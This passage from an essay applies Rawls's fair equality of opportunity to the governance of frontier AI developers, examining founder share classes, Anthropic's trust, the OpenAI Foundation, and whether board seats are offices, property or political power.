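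Rawls also considered a milder version, in which unusually talented outsiders can enter the governing class and win full acceptance. He pointed out that someone could support this and still deny fair opportunity. Likewise, the founders of an AI developer can promote a few brilliant outsiders and still deny fair opportunity, because the founders decide who gets the chance.

### Whether more goods mean more opportunity

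Whether an inequality widens opportunity depends on what counts as an opportunity. Gomberg (2010), in *Dilemmas of Rawlsian Opportunity*, finds that Rawls comes closest to explaining how an inequality could widen the chances of those with less in a passage about entrepreneurs. Their children have better prospects than the children of unskilled labourers. Rawls thought this could be just if entrepreneurs' advantages made the economy more efficient and innovation faster, and so raised labourers' prospects. Gomberg notes that the labourers in this example gain goods, so Rawls seems to assume that people with more goods have more opportunity.

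Gomberg gives two reasons to doubt this. First, some goods are positional, meaning their value depends on a person's rank, and extra possessions don't raise the rank of the people at the bottom unless they overtake someone. Second, possessions cannot replace the chance to develop complex abilities and contribute them to a group, a reason that resembles Taylor's argument from self-realization.

If extra income counted as extra opportunity, any arrangement that satisfied the difference principle would tend to satisfy the exception too, and ranking opportunity above income would have almost no effect. So the exception only makes sense if "opportunity" means something like the range and quality of the positions and activities that people can reach. Money can widen that range when it pays for schools or training, but someone has to show that it does.

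### Cheap AI and the careers of outsiders

No author appears to have applied the exception to control of AI, so the two cases below are extrapolations. In the first, a founding circle can raise capital and act quickly, so it produces cheap, capable AI sooner than an openly selected board would. People excluded from the circle then get tutoring, advice and tools that only the rich could previously afford.

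In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, describe benefits of this kind but don't use them to defend closed boards. They expect AI to help people learn skills, start small businesses and understand legal decisions, and they compare it to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s.

This case is stronger because many more people could gain a career than lose a position. In the imagined country with 40 controlling seats and a million candidates, closing the seats deprives 40 people of a position. If cheap AI enabled 1% of the million to enter a profession they could not otherwise have entered, 10,000 people would gain a career. Rawls spoke of "a wider range of more desirable alternatives", which seems to let many new options make up for the loss of one.

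However, the 10,000 careers help justify the closed seats only if they depend on the seats being closed. Cheap AI requires data centres, engineers and investors, and it isn't obvious why a company with these would have to charge more if outsiders could compete for its board. A defender could say that founders with secure control can accept years of losses to keep prices low, much as Hegel's landowners could ignore the quest for profit. That may be true of some companies, but supporting it would require comparing developers with different kinds of boards.

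The gains are also less secure than the losses, because a founding circle that gives outsiders access can later raise the price, limit what the models will do, or keep the best ones for itself. The same technology may also remove careers as well as open them. Altman and Pachocki want an automated AI researcher, and they expect AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. A fair count of the careers AI opens would subtract the ones it closes.

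The gains are hard to measure, as tutoring shows. Suppose children of rich parents score 70 on an entrance exam, equally talented children of poor parents score 60, and a university admits the top scorers. An AI tutor that adds 10 points to everyone's score leaves the admissions list unchanged. It improves the poor children's chances of a place only if it adds more to their scores than to the rich children's, which could happen if the rich already have human tutors. Even if the list stays the same, all the children may have learned something worth knowing.

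A controlled trial that reports only the average gain therefore cannot show whether AI tutoring satisfies the exception. The trial would have to report gains by family income, test pupils without the tool, and ideally follow them into jobs. A free tutor also does little for a child who lacks the motivation to use it, and Gomberg reads Rawls as believing that children from poorer classes tend to develop less motivation to train their abilities.

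### What AI companies have promised

Companies and founders have made several promises to share the benefits of AI, and most of them offer money.

Each of the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. The founders therefore hold about 10% together and have pledged about 8%. At the $965 billion valuation given in 2 News' *Philanthropy Anthropic* (2026), the pledged shares would be worth roughly $77 billion. The pledge does not open any seats, because the founders' controlling vote does not depend on how many shares they keep.

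Founders who give away most of their fortunes may indirectly help outsiders' opportunities, because they leave their children less of an advantage. Gomberg quotes a 1967 paper in which Rawls warned that large concentrations of wealth threaten equal education and open competition.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund owns the block of 846.8 million shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups, and help for workers displaced by AI as possible uses. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes the company's filing for its share listing, adds that Anthropic's board decides who receives the money until it approves a governance structure. The board may also add up to 2% more shares each time the share price rises by half. By Token Runner's arithmetic, the stake could reach about 11% once the price is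 3.375 times its level at the listing, and the fund would then be worth about seven times as much. Outsiders would have no better chance of a seat than before. The fund could satisfy the exception if it spent its money on training that led to good jobs, but the company has not committed it to doing so.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in equity and share rights at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year to more than 200 organisations, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held. This ratio makes the foundation look less generous than it was, because it began the year with only about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With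 $167 Billion* (2026), and OpenAI completed the restructuring behind the new stake only in October. Still, the foundation's holdings are a poor measure of what outsiders have received.

Claude Corps, an Anthropic programme, comes closer to offering opportunity itself. The company is spending $150 million to place 1,000 trained fellows in nonprofits for a year, and Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free use of Claude. These are real jobs, but they are few and temporary.

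In their June 2026 statement, Altman and Pachocki say they want to give everyone on Earth access to a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). They also say that many people and countries should "hold power", and they favour an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects. But they do not propose letting outsiders compete for the positions that control OpenAI.

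Altman (2026) goes furthest towards sharing control. In *Our principles*, published that April, he says that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not only by AI labs. This would give citizens influence over the people who hold the controlling positions, but not a chance to hold those positions themselves, and Altman names no procedure for giving them that influence.

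| Promise | Who makes it | What outsiders would get |
|---|---|---|
| Gift of 80% of founders' equity | Anthropic's co-founders | Money |
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Money |
| Claude Corps | Anthropic | Jobs and access |
| Grants from the foundation's stake | OpenAI Foundation | Money |
| A personal AGI for everyone | Altman and Pachocki | Access |
| Democratic decisions about AI | Altman | Some control, but no chance at a seat |

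### Danger as a reason for closed seats

The second argument for closed control is that opening it would spread dangerous capabilities. Altman acknowledges that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. An epidemic or a collapse of the financial system would destroy opportunities on a huge scale, and the poor would probably lose the most. If opening the positions made such a disaster more likely, keeping them closed would protect the people excluded from them. This argument has the form Rawls required, and it also appeals to people's physical safety, which his theory ranks above opportunity.

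A very small increase in risk would be enough to justify closing the seats. In the country with 40 seats and a million candidates, suppose a disaster would end every candidate's career. Opening the seats would then be expected to end more careers than it provided if it raised the chance of disaster by more than 40 in a million, or 1 in 25,000. But if a founding circle that nobody can remove is even slightly more reckless than a board that outsiders can join, closing the seats reduces opportunity. The case for closed seats therefore depends on whether they lead to safer decisions than open ones, and there is little direct evidence on that.

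Most of the danger seems to come from the spread of AI capabilities rather than from open competition for board seats. A capability can spread because many companies develop it, or because a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, so that anyone can run it. A government could limit the number of developers and forbid them to publish weights while still requiring them to fill their boards by open competition. Armies similarly let very few officers handle nuclear weapons without letting those officers choose their own successors.

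According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside testing and auditing of AI models as strict as the rules for aircraft, and a government power to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. This safeguard doesn't require closed seats either, because the rules would apply whoever sat on a developer's board.

People who already hold controlling positions also disagree about where the danger lies. Altman and Pachocki write that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". TechRadar contrasts Altman, who criticises people willing to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", with Amodei, who warned in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model could endanger banks and infrastructure. Altman has also called OpenAI's early fear of publishing the weights of GPT-2, one of its first language models, "a misplaced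 worry". That false alarm is a reason not to rely entirely on a developer's own estimate of the danger, especially when the estimate justifies the developer's control, though one mistake about a weak model is little evidence about the risks of much stronger ones.

Defenders of closed board seats can reply that testing before release comes too late. The board also decides what to build and how carefully to guard it, and an ambitious newcomer could weaken the safeguards. Founders who care about safety may therefore prefer to let existing members choose new ones (co-optation), because those members can judge the commitment of colleagues they have worked with for years.

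This is a reasonable worry, but it is mostly a reason for strict qualifications. Fair equality of opportunity lets an employer reject candidates who lack a relevant quality, so a developer could require security checks and a record of careful work, and let anyone who met those requirements compete. Co-optation would be necessary only if outsiders had no reliable way to recognise commitment to safety. That may be true of a young company whose work few people understand, but it becomes harder to believe as independent testers and regulators gain experience with the technology.

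## Who controls the frontier AI developers and how they got there

The third premise of the argument, that positions of control over frontier AI are not fairly open, depends on who holds those positions and how anyone else could get one. In an ordinary listed company, shareholders elect the directors with one vote per share, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. An outsider can gain influence by buying shares or persuading other shareholders. Anthropic, OpenAI and several of their competitors have changed parts of this arrangement so that a small group keeps control no matter how many shares outsiders buy.

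Founders often keep control by holding shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that about 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class.

### Anthropic's founders

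Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which describes giving the founders supervoting power as a way to insulate them from outside shareholders. In September the company asked its shareholders to approve the new voting structure, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November.

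The founders' control rests on a single Class F share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before going public, this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, so the Class F share alone can decide those three elections.

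The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes, so any four of them can control those votes, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority forms, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the votes of the ordinary Class A shares. For example, three founders might back one candidate, two back another and two back a third. If the Class A votes then split 60 to 40 between two of the candidates, the overall result is also 60 to 40. Public shareholders can thus settle an election when no four founders agree.

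Otherwise, buying shares does not give an investor control. Someone who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and could still be outvoted. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the stock and Google's at 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. The founders, who held about 10% before the listing, have the Class F share and also vote their own Class A shares.

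Outside shareholders cannot eliminate the Class F share because they cannot win a general vote against it. The share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers.

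Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the founders may also name successors in a confidential ranking. Outsiders cannot apply to join them, and even helping to start the company was not always enough to be included. Mann has no say over the Class F share, although he has been with Anthropic since its founding in January 2021 and co-leads its experimental division. A spokesperson told a newspaper that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder. Anthropic says it gave the seven this power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

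### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and can remove the other four directors through a single Class T share. One of the four seats needs an additional approval.

Anthropic explained the reasoning behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Customers and suppliers can negotiate terms that protect their interests, but the public cannot, although AI may seriously harm people who never deal with the company. Directors who answer only to shareholders have little incentive to consider that harm. The founders therefore wanted a majority of directors to answer to people with no stake in the profits. Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, already provided for an early version of the trust.

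Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search with interviews. Since then the trustees have chosen new trustees themselves, by majority vote and after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Four of the five positions were filled at the time of the listing, so a newcomer needed the support of three trustees.

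One of Anthropic's founders gets advance notice of new trustees because she sits on the company's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most directors. The trust has that power, so Anthropic could put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. The published rules do not give the committee a veto over new trustees.

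*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier says the prospectus has no explicit rule giving the board the final decision on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. He calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

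In early October 2026, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a resignation in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), the chief executive could break ties on the board, so the vacancy gave Amodei the deciding vote. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

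The 2023 design also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the law scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) call this shareholder power a "kill switch", which they think protects investors but makes the trustees less able to defend the public. The full terms were not public when they wrote in May.

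The listing added a different route. Anthropic's employees, other than the co-founders, receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders therefore have a possible way around the trustees, although neither group can elect the whole board alone. The trustees have no equivalent way to remove the founders from Founder LLC.

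### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares, but its control comes from a special Class N share. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) describes this share as giving the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. The Foundation would keep this power even if it sold all of its 26% stake.

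California's attorney general made the arrangement a condition of allowing the restructuring. Under a memorandum with the state, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Bracy and her co-author, who campaign for stricter oversight of OpenAI, add that the attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into the company.

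The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and neither investors nor the public can vote them out. Fried and Reiter call such directors "fully insulated", since OpenAI's investors have no kill switch like the one at Anthropic. State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue them for breaking charity law, but this does not give them a general power to pick the directors.

The Foundation's board, which supervises the company, has largely the same members as the company's own board. Bret Taylor chairs both, and the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that directors who sit on both boards may find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs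 the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote.

Christiano was also one of Anthropic's first trustees, so he has helped oversee two competing developers. Very few people have this combination of technical knowledge and experience, and both organisations fill such positions by invitation.

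Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the company's directors hired, or his delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's safety committee can step in after that decision, so the Foundation has the formal power to stop a release.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

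On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to dismiss him without anyone's permission. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board, and OpenAI's employees had no vote.

Altman's removal lasted four days. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. An AI developer is worth little without its researchers, so the directors could not keep Altman out without risking the company they were supposed to govern. He came back as chief executive, and all but one of the original directors left. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors endangered investors and also harmed their own mission, because some of the firm's most safety-minded researchers later left to start ventures that could compete with it.

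The directors' motives remain in dispute. Fried and Reiter think they acted at least partly out of concern for OpenAI's safety mission. An independent review commissioned by the new board found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. Former directors have since testified in court that Altman misled them, as Fortune (2026) notes in its account of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026.

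Whatever their motives, the episode shows that directors can have the legal power to dismiss an executive without being able to make the dismissal last. Employees and investors could undo Altman's dismissal by threatening to withdraw their labour and money. This makes it harder to say who held the positions of control at OpenAI in 2023. The directors held them on paper, but in practice Altman's position was stronger than theirs, even though he had no special shares.

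One case cannot show how often this happens, but Fried and Reiter describe a similar one at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. The directors had formal authority over the mission, but Unilever could get around them because it controlled operations and finance.

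Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty. Their four directors could outvote the other three to dismiss Dario Amodei, but the founders would still have 50.1% of the general vote, and the employees might side with them. OpenAI's employees won by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees could do the same and, on Mowshowitz's reading, could also join the founders in a formal vote to overrule the trust. A successful dismissal would probably require the support of many employees, or at least of some founders.

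### Other developers in the United States and China

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' control comes from shares with ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg held about three-fifths of Meta's. Shareholders elect the directors of both companies every year, but Zuckerberg can decide the result at Meta alone, and Page and Brin can decide it at Alphabet if they vote together.

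Founders who control the vote can still hand day-to-day management to someone else. Sundar Pichai joined Google as a product manager in 2004 and became chief executive of Alphabet in 2019, while Page and Brin kept their voting majority. Employees can therefore reach the top of such a company, but they depend on the directors whom the founders elect.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2026. Musk holds most of SpaceX's votes, so other shareholders cannot remove him without his consent.

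In China, Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang had co-founded, and controlled DeepSeek as of 2025. Yang Zhilin, a founder of Moonshot AI, is its chief executive. The company makes the Kimi models, and its investors include Alibaba.

Alibaba uses an arrangement closer to Anthropic's trust. A group of senior managers, the Alibaba Partnership, has the right to nominate most of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can temporarily appoint someone else. Existing partners elect new ones. Most partners are managers who own Alibaba shares, whereas Anthropic's trustees cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

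### State officials

Some public officials can also limit what these companies do. In the United States, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review OpenAI's restructuring because they regulate the charity that controls the company. Voters elect both officials, so an outsider can openly campaign for these positions. They have power only over companies with a relevant link to their state, and that power concerns charity and corporate law more than the design of models.

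Federal officials have other powers. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can delay a company's sale of shares. Bracy's coalition asked the commission to pause OpenAI's planned listing or attach conditions to it until the company disclosed more about its governance. The president nominates the heads of both agencies and the Senate confirms them. None of these powers gives officials a general right to approve new models, and Fried and Reiter describe the government's ability to regulate AI as limited.

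Chinese officials have more direct power over releases. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public and could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Communist Party and state leaders choose the officials in charge, and ordinary citizens have no vote on these appointments.

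### Who the holders are

Six of the seven members of Founder LLC are men, and two of the seven are siblings. Anthropic's first five trustees included one woman, Kanika Bahl. At the listing, all four trustees were men. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The directors the trust elected include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

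Anthropic's trustees and the directors they chose had already held top positions at other institutions. This may be a sensible way to find experienced people, but whatever prevents someone from leading a large company, university or government department also reduces their chances of becoming a trustee or director. The founders had a different background, and several had been researchers at OpenAI before they left to start Anthropic.

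These careers reveal little about class origin, the main concern of fair equality of opportunity. US securities rules require companies to describe their directors' recent business experience, but not their parents' jobs or income. Even complete family histories for so few people would not show whether Rawls's test is met, because the test also requires information about the people who never obtained a seat.

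### Five routes to control

Founding the company is the most powerful route to control at Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and DeepSeek. Unlike people who took the other routes, the founders created the company and kept control as it grew, rather than taking over an existing position. Someone who missed the founding of Anthropic can no longer become one of its founders, though they can start a rival if they can pay for it.

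Anthropic's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Alibaba's partners choose their own new members, a practice called co-optation. Outsiders can join, as Bernanke, Vélez and Vince did, but only if the existing members want them. Unlike in an open competition, nobody has to consider every applicant or explain why they rejected one.

A buyer can gain control of an AI developer if the seller has control to sell. Google gained control of the AI laboratory DeepMind by buying it in 2014. Amazon and Google later bought large stakes in Anthropic without gaining general voting rights. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers instead have contractual rights, for example over when it may draw on their financing. These rights could give the suppliers influence, though there is no evidence that they have used them to pressure the company.

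The trustees appoint four of Anthropic's directors, the Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and boards appoint chief executives. These appointees can have great power over a company's decisions, but those who appoint them can usually remove them. The Altman case is the main exception so far.

Shareholders can in principle elect any candidate who wins enough votes. At Anthropic, the election for three board seats could become competitive if the founders could not agree, or once the Class F share lapses. The trust would still elect the other four directors.

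| Developer | Who has control | By what instrument | Who can remove them | Can an outsider compete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (three directors) | Seven co-founders | Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote | No outside shareholder; the share lapses when fewer than three founders remain for 90 days | No, except for board seats if the founders disagree |
| Anthropic (four directors) | Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Class T share | Trustees can decline to renew a colleague's term; others can override the trust | Only by winning over the current trustees |
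| OpenAI | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Class N share | Fellow directors; attorneys general can enforce charity law | Only by winning over the current directors |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Majority of votes | Nobody without Musk's consent | No |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Shares with ten votes each | Nobody while they vote together | Not for control; employees can become chief executive |
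| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shares with ten votes each | Nobody without Zuckerberg's consent | No |
| Alibaba | Alibaba Partnership | Right to nominate most directors | Existing partners | Only by winning over the current partners |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Founder's ownership | No outside shareholder | No |

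## Office, property or political power

Premise 2 of the argument is that positions of control over frontier AI fall under fair equality of opportunity. Whether they do depends on what Anthropic's founders, the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Mark Zuckerberg hold. If they hold offices, Rawls's opportunity clause applies directly. If they hold property, it is hard to see why anyone else should get a chance at it, just as nobody is owed a chance at a neighbour's house. If they hold political power, a fair contest for the job may not be enough.

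### Three definitions

An office is a role defined by public rules, which set its holder's powers and duties, how people enter the role, and how they can be removed. This follows Rawls, who understood an institution as a public system of rules that defines offices and positions together with their rights and duties. A judge, for example, may not sell the post or leave it to their children, and when the judge dies the state appoints a successor.

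A property right lets its holder use something, exclude others from it, and transfer the right by sale, gift or bequest. A bicycle's owner, for example, does not need a reason to refuse to lend it.

Political power is the power to set the shared terms of life for people who cannot easily leave. A city council that sets speed limits has political power, but a golf club committee that sets a dress code doesn't, because members who dislike the code can play elsewhere. This definition is wider than Rawls's. He held that political power is always coercive power, backed by the government's sanctions, and that people normally enter a political society by birth and leave it by death. No AI company can imprison anyone, so none has political power in his sense. The definition used here keeps his point about leaving but drops the requirement of force, because a decision can change the terms of people's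 lives without threatening them.

The three categories can overlap. A prime minister holds an office that carries political power, and some European states once sold offices as property.

### The principle that governs each

Fair equality of opportunity governs offices by its own wording.

Rawls's first principle protects a property right only if that right is a basic liberty. His list of basic liberties in *A Theory of Justice* includes a right to hold personal property but excludes the right to own means of production and freedom of contract as understood in the doctrine of laissez-faire. In his 2001 restatement, he argued that people need some personal property to be independent and respect themselves, and therefore to develop their two moral powers, but that they do not need a right to own means of production for this. He also refused to treat an equal right to take part in controlling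 the means of production as basic. So neither a founder nor an excluded outsider can claim control of an AI developer as a basic liberty. Rawls left the choice between private and social ownership to each society's history and circumstances.

Gabriel quotes a minimum list of basic liberties from Rawls that includes no property right. It covers thought and conscience, political liberty and association, the integrity of the person, and the rule of law. Gabriel also notes that Rawls allowed the list to vary with a society's technology, and suggests adding a right to privacy. A founder who wanted to add ownership of companies would have to show that people need it to pursue their idea of a good life. Very few people own a controlling stake in a company, and most others seem able to pursue their idea of a good life without one. Followers of Robert Nozick reject Rawls's list altogether.

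Rawls counted the legally recognised forms of property as part of the basic structure, so his second principle still governs ownership of companies through general rules. A legislature must choose laws on shares, inheritance and mergers that keep opportunity fair and benefit the worst off, but it need not hold a competition for each piece of property.

For political power, Rawls required the fair value of the political liberties, meaning that citizens with similar gifts and motivation should have roughly equal chances of influencing policy and reaching positions of authority, whatever their class or wealth. He gave this guarantee only to the political liberties because politics has limited space, so one citizen's influence leaves less room for others.

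Fair value is a stronger demand than fair equality of opportunity in two respects. It belongs to the first principle, so it outranks both fair equality of opportunity and gains in income. It also covers influence over decisions, while fair equality of opportunity covers only the chance to hold the position. It may be weaker in one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the talent people are born with from the talent they have developed. Suppose two people are born with the same gift for politics, but only one attends a school that teaches public speaking. Fair equality of opportunity requires equal prospects for both. On the encyclopedia's reading, fair value requires equal prospects only for people whose developed talent is equal, so it would not by itself help the one who missed the training.

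The encyclopedia also describes a difficulty that the philosopher David Estlund has raised for fair value. Limits on political spending by wealthy people might prevent contributions that would have improved public debate and led to more just laws. Someone who cares only about just outcomes would then relax the limits. A similar defence of AI developers would be that a few well-informed insiders make better decisions than a public with equal influence. Rawls's ranking does not allow giving up equal influence only to raise the income of the worst off, but it might allow it if the insiders protected the basic liberties.

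### The case for calling it an office

Anthropic's trustees are the clearest example. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who helped design the Long-Term Benefit Trust call it a "purpose trust". Its trustees must use their powers to make the company combine profit with its mission, whereas trustees of a family trust manage assets for named beneficiaries. Anthropic's trustees may request the information they need, though the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers. They choose their own successors, as the lawyers note nonprofit hospital boards do, but must first consult the directors and the chief executive. The company can enforce the terms of the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

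Directors also have duties that owners of ordinary property lack. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

The political theorist David Ciepley makes a more general case in *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), arguing that business corporations are neither purely private nor purely public because they depend on powers that only a state can grant. A corporation is a legal person that can own assets and outlive its founders. Its shareholders usually lose no more than they invested, even if the company injures somebody who never agreed to that limit. A shareholder cannot withdraw a portion of the company's assets, and a shareholder's personal creditors cannot seize those assets. People could not create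 all these arrangements by contract, because the arrangements also bind people who did not sign. Shareholders therefore own shares, while the corporation owns the assets, and the directors who control the assets get their authority from a charter that the state recognises. Ciepley compares this to a franchise, in which the state delegates some governing authority to private people.

If Ciepley is right, public law creates the seats on a developer's board, and they resemble offices more than possessions. But states now grant charters to almost anyone who files the forms. An incorporated bakery has the same legal privileges as Anthropic, and few people think its board seats should be open to all. The charter argument probably shows that the state may attach conditions to corporate control, but not which corporations need which conditions. A case for open boards at AI developers therefore has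 to rely on something that distinguishes them from bakeries.

The seats also lack some features of a full office. The rules of an office should be public, but the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies need not disclose much. Enforcement is also limited, because Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only stockholders with a large enough holding sue over the directors' duty to balance interests. The people the company affects cannot sue on that ground, although the directors must balance their interests too. These defects may show only that the offices are badly designed, since a judge who works in secret still holds an office.

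### The case for calling it property

On the shareholder view, a company belongs to its investors. The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that executives are employees of the owners, and that an executive who spends the company's money on social causes is in effect taxing the owners without authority. On this view, control is part of ownership, and outsiders have no better claim to it than to the dividends.

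The contractual view is more flexible. Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, described a company as a nexus of contracts among investors, managers, workers and suppliers. No party has to be the owner, and the parties may divide votes and profits however they like. The founders' extra votes are then one term of a bargain that investors can refuse. Anthropic warned buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, according to the Reuters report reproduced in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

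Investors have often done well out of such bargains. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's figures on technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with more than one class of shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the higher returns, since founders of the most promising companies are probably best placed to demand extra votes. But the figures make it harder to argue that founder control harms shareholders.

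Neither view deals much with people outside the bargain. Investors can agree among themselves on who will decide whether to release a dangerous model, but their agreement gives no one else a reason to accept the decision. Anthropic set up its trust partly because the public has no such bargain with the company. The appeal to contract is also weak in Rawls's theory because the freedom of contract it relies on is not a basic liberty.

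The property view is strongest on a narrower point, that the founders did not win an existing position that others might have won. If they had never started Anthropic, nobody would hold its Class F share. But this point concerns how they gained control, and an office can also have a first holder.

### The case for calling it political power

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that government exists wherever some people can give orders to others and back them with sanctions. A government is private when the people under it have no say in how it works and no standing to hold it to account. By this test, most workplaces are private governments. An employer can tell workers when to speak, search their bags, and in much of the United States dismiss them for what they write on social media in their free time.

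Anderson rejects the usual reply that workers can quit. She argues that the freedom to leave does not settle what kind of government people live under, since Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. The comparison is a little unfair, because changing jobs is usually easier than changing countries, but it shows that the freedom to leave depends on how hard it is to leave.

Anderson's argument concerns employees, but an AI developer has only a few thousand employees and gives no orders to the public. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) fills this gap by explaining how people who control AI systems have power over everybody else. They can affect people's interests directly, change their options, or shape what they believe and want. For instance, when a model refuses a request, it removes an option from the user, and Lazar describes this as a way of governing users through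 the model.

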